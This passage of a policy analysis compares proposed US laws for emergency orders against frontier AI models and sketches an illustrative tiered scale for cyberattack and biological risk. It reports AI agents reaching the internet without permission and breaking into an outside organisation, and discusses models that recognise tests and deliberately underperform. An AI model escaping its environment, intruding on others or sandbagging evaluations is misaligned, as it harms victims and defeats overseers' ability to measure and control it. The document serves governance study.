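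The phrase "single incident", which was not in the June draft, narrows the trigger further. Suppose criminals used one model to break into 1,000 companies and caused $2 million of damage at each. The damage would total $2 billion, but it would reach the limit only if officials treated the whole campaign as one incident. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in the autumn were scattered in this way.

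Supporters of a high threshold reply that a lower one would invite arbitrary orders, and they can point to the disputed withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. If any plausible danger were enough to justify an order, a secretary could use the power to punish a company or favor its rival.

This is a serious worry, but a high harm threshold does little to address it, because an official who wants to block a model can always predict the 51 deaths needed to meet it. Such an official is restrained by having to write down the evidence, defend it at a hearing and start again when the order expires. With those protections in place, a somewhat lower threshold would be less dangerous than it sounds.

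The published descriptions don't include a minimum probability of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending a model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $2 billion and would prevent half of the loss. If the loss would be $100 billion, the suspension is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 4%. If the loss would be exactly $1 billion, the suspension is never worthwhile, because it costs more than the disaster. So a model could meet the legal threshold even when a cheaper order, such as limiting access to vetted customers, would make more sense than a suspension.

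### A capable hacker with no victims

An example is a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, trained by one of the largest developers with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. With its safeguards off, it has broken into a hardened test network in every attempt. Nobody has been attacked with it, and the developer plans to release it in ten days with safeguards that block most misuse.

California could do very little before the release. Its law would require the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but there would be no incident to report, and the state has no power to block the model.

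Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could probably issue a provisional order, because a model that can break into a company without human help could foreseeably do $1 billion of damage at a power company, for example. The final order would be harder to defend, because the test network had no security team and the release version has safeguards. The developer would argue that the risk was neither material nor imminent. A narrow order that limited access to vetted customers would have the best chance of surviving. The secretary could also choose not to act and would not have to explain why.

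The MONITOR Act would bar the developer from releasing the model without approval, so officials would not need to prove any danger to stop the release. This is the only one of the five proposals under which a slow government would delay a release by default, and it would delay harmless models too. Like any trigger tied to release, it would not cover models that the developer uses only internally.

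The government would learn of the test results earliest under the SAFE AI Act, because its evaluators would be inside the company when the results came in. Whether they could stop the release would depend on whether the model posed a "serious and immediate danger". It would be hard to argue that the danger was immediate ten days before launch, with no victims. The argument would be easier if the developer were about to publish the weights, because nobody could recall them.

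It is harder to predict whether the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to this model. Lieu's office describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which would cover this model based on its capabilities alone. The Roll Call article *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a power for emergencies such as a loss of control, and no such emergency has occurred here. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which models and incidents count, so the trigger is not yet defined. The bill would require companies to have a working off switch in advance, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company without one and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

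Anthropic's draft would probably lead to much the same argument as the FRONTIER Act, because both rely on the same scale of harm and use outside evaluators. The draft reportedly includes the power to block a release, and in this case the release is still ten days away.

If the developer had found a more efficient method and trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the FRONTIER Act would no longer apply. The government could not use the Act's emergency power, and the Act's ban on improvised orders would not protect the model, because the ban covers only models above the threshold. The Commerce Department could still try another export-control letter like the one of June 12.

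## Comparing the cases: a tiered federal scale for AI and its limits

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the proposals in Congress, would give the commerce secretary an emergency power but let the secretary judge how strongly to use it. Influenza planners decided more of this in advance, using scales that tied stronger evidence to stronger measures. Whether a federal scale for AI could work depends on how closely the evidence about models resembles the evidence about viruses.

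### How the evidence compares

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* argues that pandemic preparedness is a good model for AI because governments in both fields have to handle urgent threats under great uncertainty. It concedes that scientists understand biological agents much better than frontier models, and that AI threats are more varied. The two AI threats in the table differ from each other almost as much as they differ from influenza.

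| | Pandemic influenza | AI and cyberattack | AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Infected people and chains of infection | Successful attacks on test networks, real break-ins | Scores on partial tests, expert judgments |
| Who sees it first | Doctors and public laboratories | The developer, sometimes a victim | The developer |
| Can an independent test confirm it? | Yes, from a sample | Yes, if the developer gives access | Only in part, and a trial takes months |
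| Do past events give a baseline? | Yes, four pandemics since 1918 and a season every year | For ordinary cybercrime, roughly | No |
| How fast it changes | Cases can double in days | Abilities double in months and sometimes jump | Unknown |
| Who pays for a false alarm | Families, schools, taxpayers | The developer, its customers, defenders who use the model | The developer and legitimate researchers |
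| Can officials undo the measures? | Mostly, but not lost schooling or spent money | Mostly | Mostly |

AI's cyberattack capabilities resemble the influenza case more closely than its biological capabilities do, mainly because a second tester can repeat the experiment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found similar abilities in models from two rival developers. The institute sees these abilities increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, officials can't limit their attention to companies that set out to build hacking tools.

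The lack of baselines is a bigger problem. A health agency can recognize a bad influenza season because it has data on ordinary ones. Even ordinary cybercrime is hard to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A trigger based on reported losses might go off because reporting improved rather than because crime increased. Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines for AI harms will take years of data, probably pooled across developers because private companies hold most of it.

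AI abilities also change less smoothly than case counts. Officials who see 100 influenza cases can estimate when they will see 1,600, but the success rate on the hardest British test network rose from zero to 100% in a few months. A federal threshold would need a safety buffer between the result that triggers a measure and the ability that officials fear. Company frameworks leave different buffers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

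Most measures against a model are easier to reverse than a long school closure. Fable 5 was back on sale less than three weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. But the effects of failing to act can be permanent if the developer then publishes the model's weights. This is a reason for a short hold before any such publication, even on weak evidence. A mistaken hold would hurt a few companies, whereas closing schools hurts millions of families. But those companies have good lawyers and access to the White House, so they would be much better placed to fight the trigger.

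### Developers can react to a threshold

In a pandemic, governments sometimes react to the thresholds themselves, as ministers did before Phase 6 in 2009, although the virus does not. The problem is more concentrated with AI because the same company builds the model and supplies much of the evidence about it.

A developer might respond to a threshold by strengthening its safeguards, which is what a government wants. But it could also train the model to score just below a known limit, or test the model less thoroughly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites results in which models got further through a simulated attack when testers let them process more text, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of leveling off. Running fewer attempts can also hide a capability. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs has an 11% chance of failing ten runs in a row, but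 a 33% chance of failing five.

A company can also reinterpret the threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its threshold for new biological weapons, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and rewrote the definition in May. The explanation is plausible because the old wording was loose. But a government could not rely on a threshold that the company may reword after its models have arguably crossed it.

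*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes fixing the number of runs, the token budget and the testing software beforehand, which would prevent some of this. Its lowest threshold is a success rate "distinguishable from zero" on The Last Ones, the institute's small, weakly defended network. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run.

This condition is weaker than it seems because, under the statistical method it specifies, a single success always puts the lower end of the interval above zero (about 0.3% for one success in ten runs). One lucky run could therefore still trigger the rule. Requiring at least two successes in ten runs would be a simple improvement.

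### What researchers propose

Governments can work around disputes over thresholds by preparing their response first. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. They propose rating government capabilities against many different scenarios and building the ones that help in most of them. In their pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, so a government could start building both capabilities before settling its thresholds. Some scenarios in which developers lost control of a model required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, which suggests that partial preparation might achieve little.

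The pilot is very limited. The research team assigned the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. The method also sets no triggers, which the paper calls "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit", so a government that followed it could have a working off switch but no rule for when to use it.

Preparation also works better if companies and agencies know each other's plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file if-then plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would state the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it. Mengesha draws on experiments about climate change in which cooperation collapsed when participants did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred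 to cooperate.

Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, that companies or bureaucracies might capture the choice of scenarios, and that a full registry could create false confidence. One proposed remedy is a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act when its trigger is met. But someone would have to prove that the trigger had been met, and the company would usually hold the evidence.

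Governments could use the escalation framework by Gomez and colleagues for incidents that cross borders. The case for its early triggers is that developers see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm never see the event that caused it. The framework also treats irreversible damage as a separate reason to escalate, since a moderate but permanent harm may deserve more attention than a larger temporary one.

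The weak point of a tiered scale is the data it depends on. Gomez and Machado stress that even well-designed triggers fail if nobody has defined the harm or holds the information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An American warning might therefore reach a government where nobody is responsible for receiving it.

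China has gone furthest in adding AI to an existing emergency system. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Chinese emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Official guidelines from 2025 apply these phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends requiring developers to adopt safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which would support prevention and monitoring. The approach is attractive because officials already know the system from earthquakes and epidemics. It also makes recovery a separate phase, with reviews that look for failures without assigning blame, and regular exercises.

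However, company frameworks do little for rescue and recovery, and they cover only dangers that somebody has thought to test for. They also depend on companies keeping their word. Eight of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework had not done so, including all three Chinese companies.

### An illustrative scale for cyberattack

The following scale is an illustration with invented numbers. No agency has proposed it, and it assumes that Congress has given these officials the necessary powers. The order of abilities in the first three tiers loosely follows *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The top tier adds an attack on an actively defended network.

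| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator: test | Takes over a weakly defended network in 2 of 10 runs | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in 3 widely used programs | Takes over a hardened network with no planted route in 5 of 10 runs | Takes over a hardened network in 2 of 10 runs while a security team defends it |
| Indicator: event | Reaches the internet or an internal system without permission | Breaks into an outside organization | Breaks into several well-secured organizations | Disrupts an essential service, such as a power grid |
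| Data source | Developer's test results and security alerts | Developer, victims, employees | Government testers with access before release | Government testers, FBI, infrastructure operators |
| Confirming test | CAISI repeats the runs | A second laboratory reproduces the attacks | CAISI uses a second network that the developer has not seen | A different team defends a second network |
| Decision-maker | Nobody, the measure is automatic | Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Secretary of Commerce | President |
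| Deadline | 24 hours | 3 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Measure | Developer gives CAISI the test records of all its frontier models | Warn software makers and essential services, give defenders early access | Vetted customers only, until the safeguards pass an outside test | Suspend release and most internal use |
| Standing down | A year without a related incident and with four reviews of the records | Software makers have fixed the flaws | Safeguards pass, or models already on sale can do the same. Lapses after 45 days unless renewed | Lapses after 30 days unless renewed on new evidence |

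Either indicator is enough to meet a threshold. For an event, investigators would check computer logs in place of the confirming test.

At Tier 1 the deadline runs from when the developer sees the result or event. At the other tiers it runs from confirmation, which may take no more than ten days. If CAISI can't finish in that time, perhaps because the developer has withheld access, the deciding official has to use whatever evidence exists. A developer may not release a model that seems to have reached Tier 3 or 4 until the official has decided or the deadline has passed. Above Tier 1 the official may decline to act but has to publish the reasons.

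The tier determines only how strong the measures are. Their timing depends on how close the ability is to reaching people outside the company, and the scale tracks this with stages borrowed from CDC: Alert, Standby and Activate. A model goes on Alert when a result or event appears to meet a threshold, and on Standby once officials confirm it. It moves to Activate when the developer plans a release within 14 days, someone steals the weights, or the model has already acted outside its test environment.

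For example, a Tier 3 model that a few researchers use on a sealed network would stay on Standby, with the secretary's decision made and the order ready. If someone stole a Tier 1 model, it would go straight to Activate, but only Tier 1 measures would apply. Sharing records and warning defenders could begin before Activate, since these steps take little effort and help most when done early.

### Three events of 2026

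**The first simulated network (April).** Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the full attack would take people 20 hours. This result would have triggered Tier 1, as would that of GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 runs later that month. A shared threshold would have treated the two companies alike, whereas only OpenAI had a cyberattack threshold of its own, even though Anthropic's model did at least as well.

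GPT-5.5 would have met the threshold by the narrowest possible margin. A model with a true success rate of 20% gets fewer than two successes in ten runs about 38% of the time. That kind of error is tolerable for an undemanding measure like sharing records.

Officials would have disagreed about Tier 2. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Mythos Preview found a real software flaw by itself and produced five new exploits, compared with two for an earlier Claude model. Some officials would have asked whether the affected programs were widely used. Others would have pointed to TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that had found 203 unknown flaws in open-source software, and asked whether the scale should rate models or the systems people build from them.

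There was no data for the higher tiers. The test network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

OpenAI's agents met the Tier 1 event indicator in late May, when they reached the internet without permission, and the Tier 2 indicator in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. At the time, the government would have lacked the data to act on either. In May it depended on OpenAI's staff recognizing what they had seen. In July the FBI knew about the break-in but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, so a three-day deadline would have led to a decision by July 23, two days after the public found out. Anthropic's January incident would have stayed hidden until August.

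The scale might still have helped, because GPT-5.5 had already met Tier 1 in April. By May, CAISI would have been receiving test records for all of OpenAI's frontier models, including research prototypes. But its staff might not have noticed the problem, since Anthropic missed an incident when it first searched its own records.

Officials would also have argued about the wording. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. One official might call this access without permission, and another might call it a staff mistake. They could also disagree about whether a dormant wiki counts as an outside organization.

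**The hardened network (December).** The results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* would clearly have triggered Tier 3, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the threshold is 5 of 10. The institute finished testing on November 13. CAISI would have had until November 23 to try a second network, and the commerce secretary until November 28 to decide. OpenAI released the model on November 17, so the scale would have delayed the release by up to 11 days.

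The secretary would have had evidence for either decision. Several of the test conditions had favored the models. In an outside evaluation by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra, the slightly older model, succeeded in 59% of end-to-end attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of the hardest challenges on real software. An order would have required an outside test of the public version's safeguards, but it might have changed little else for customers because OpenAI already limited its most permissive version to vetted professionals. Nobody could have applied Tier 4, because the institute had not yet put a security team on the network.

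The scale has a gap before that. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The announcement was neither a result on a hardened network nor an event, so a company's warning about its own model would not have raised the level on the scale. Such a statement should be enough for Alert.

If a model that anyone can download reaches Tier 3, restricting the others achieves very little, so the rule for standing down correctly ends the restriction, much as CDC's 2008 intervals ended the screening of travelers. But the danger is then greater than before, so Tier 2's warnings and early access for defenders would have to continue.

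### What biology would need

The same scale would not work for biological weapons because nobody has an equivalent of the test network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried its method on biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where the main obstacle is information. The later stages, which matter most for the harm, have no agreed tests.

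This makes it hard to translate a test score into danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack requires one step that depends on information, with a 40% chance of success, and two practical steps with a 10% chance each. The whole attack succeeds 0.4% of the time. If AI raises the first step to 80%, the total doubles, but only to 0.8%. But a step that people can complete in more than one way is easier than any single route suggests. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. An official who saw only the score for the first step could not tell which of these cases applied.

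A biological scale would therefore need several partial indicators. Quick written tests could put a model on Alert, and a panel of experts could score it on a fixed list of questions, as CDC does for animal viruses. Laboratory trials with novices are too slow to guide a release, but running them every year or so could show whether the written tests predict anything. The inexpensive measures would start when a developer can't rule out the danger.

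The event indicator should be a single case, much as one human infection with a new influenza virus is enough to trigger a report to WHO. The measures would also differ. Software makers can often fix a flaw within days, but a vaccine takes months. Work on vaccines and the screening of orders for genetic material should therefore begin at a lower tier.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services would also need a formal role. Open Forum's article makes the same point about Australia's plans, arguing that a cyber plan brings in the wrong people if a model guides someone through making a biological weapon, because nobody has breached a computer system.

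### Gaming, aging and false alarms

Using several indicators makes a scale harder to game, but the benefit depends heavily on how officials combine them. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of hiding a dangerous ability from each of three tests, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model.

| Rule | Dangerous model escapes | Harmless model sets off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
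| One positive test is enough | 0.8% | 14% |
| Two positive tests required | 10% | 0.7% |

The first rule suits the less burdensome measures of Tiers 1 and 2, and the second suits the more burdensome ones above them. Both rows assume that the tests fail independently. A model that recognized tests and deliberately underperformed might pass all three, which is a strong reason to count real incidents as well as scores.

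Mandatory review dates would help keep thresholds current, but annual reviews would be too slow. If cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, they grow nearly sixfold in a year and about 1.6-fold in three months. Mengesha and colleagues describe 15 scenarios that federal planners wrote in the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism. Without reviews, these went on shaping the government's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. A quarterly review would be reasonable, with an extra one whenever a model passes a test in most of its runs.

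Every review of a threshold is also a chance to weaken it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the policy director of the research group METR warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. To limit this, the old threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it, and no change should apply to a model that is already on Alert. A rule like the second would have prevented Anthropic, in May 2025, from narrowing its security standard for a model it was about to place under that standard.

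False alarms are the best argument for triggers that require officials only to make a decision. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. If officials can review the evidence and decline to act, a mistaken alarm takes some of their time and may briefly delay a release. The risk is that they will always decline. A secretary under pressure from a large company could publish two paragraphs of weak reasons, with no further consequences.

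A stronger default would help, with the measure taking effect unless the official refuses in writing before the deadline. This seems right for Tier 3, where officials can easily reverse a mistaken delay but perhaps not a mistaken release. It is harder to defend for Tier 4, because hospitals and power companies may already depend on the model, and suspending it without an official's decision could cause the kind of disruption the scale is supposed to prevent.
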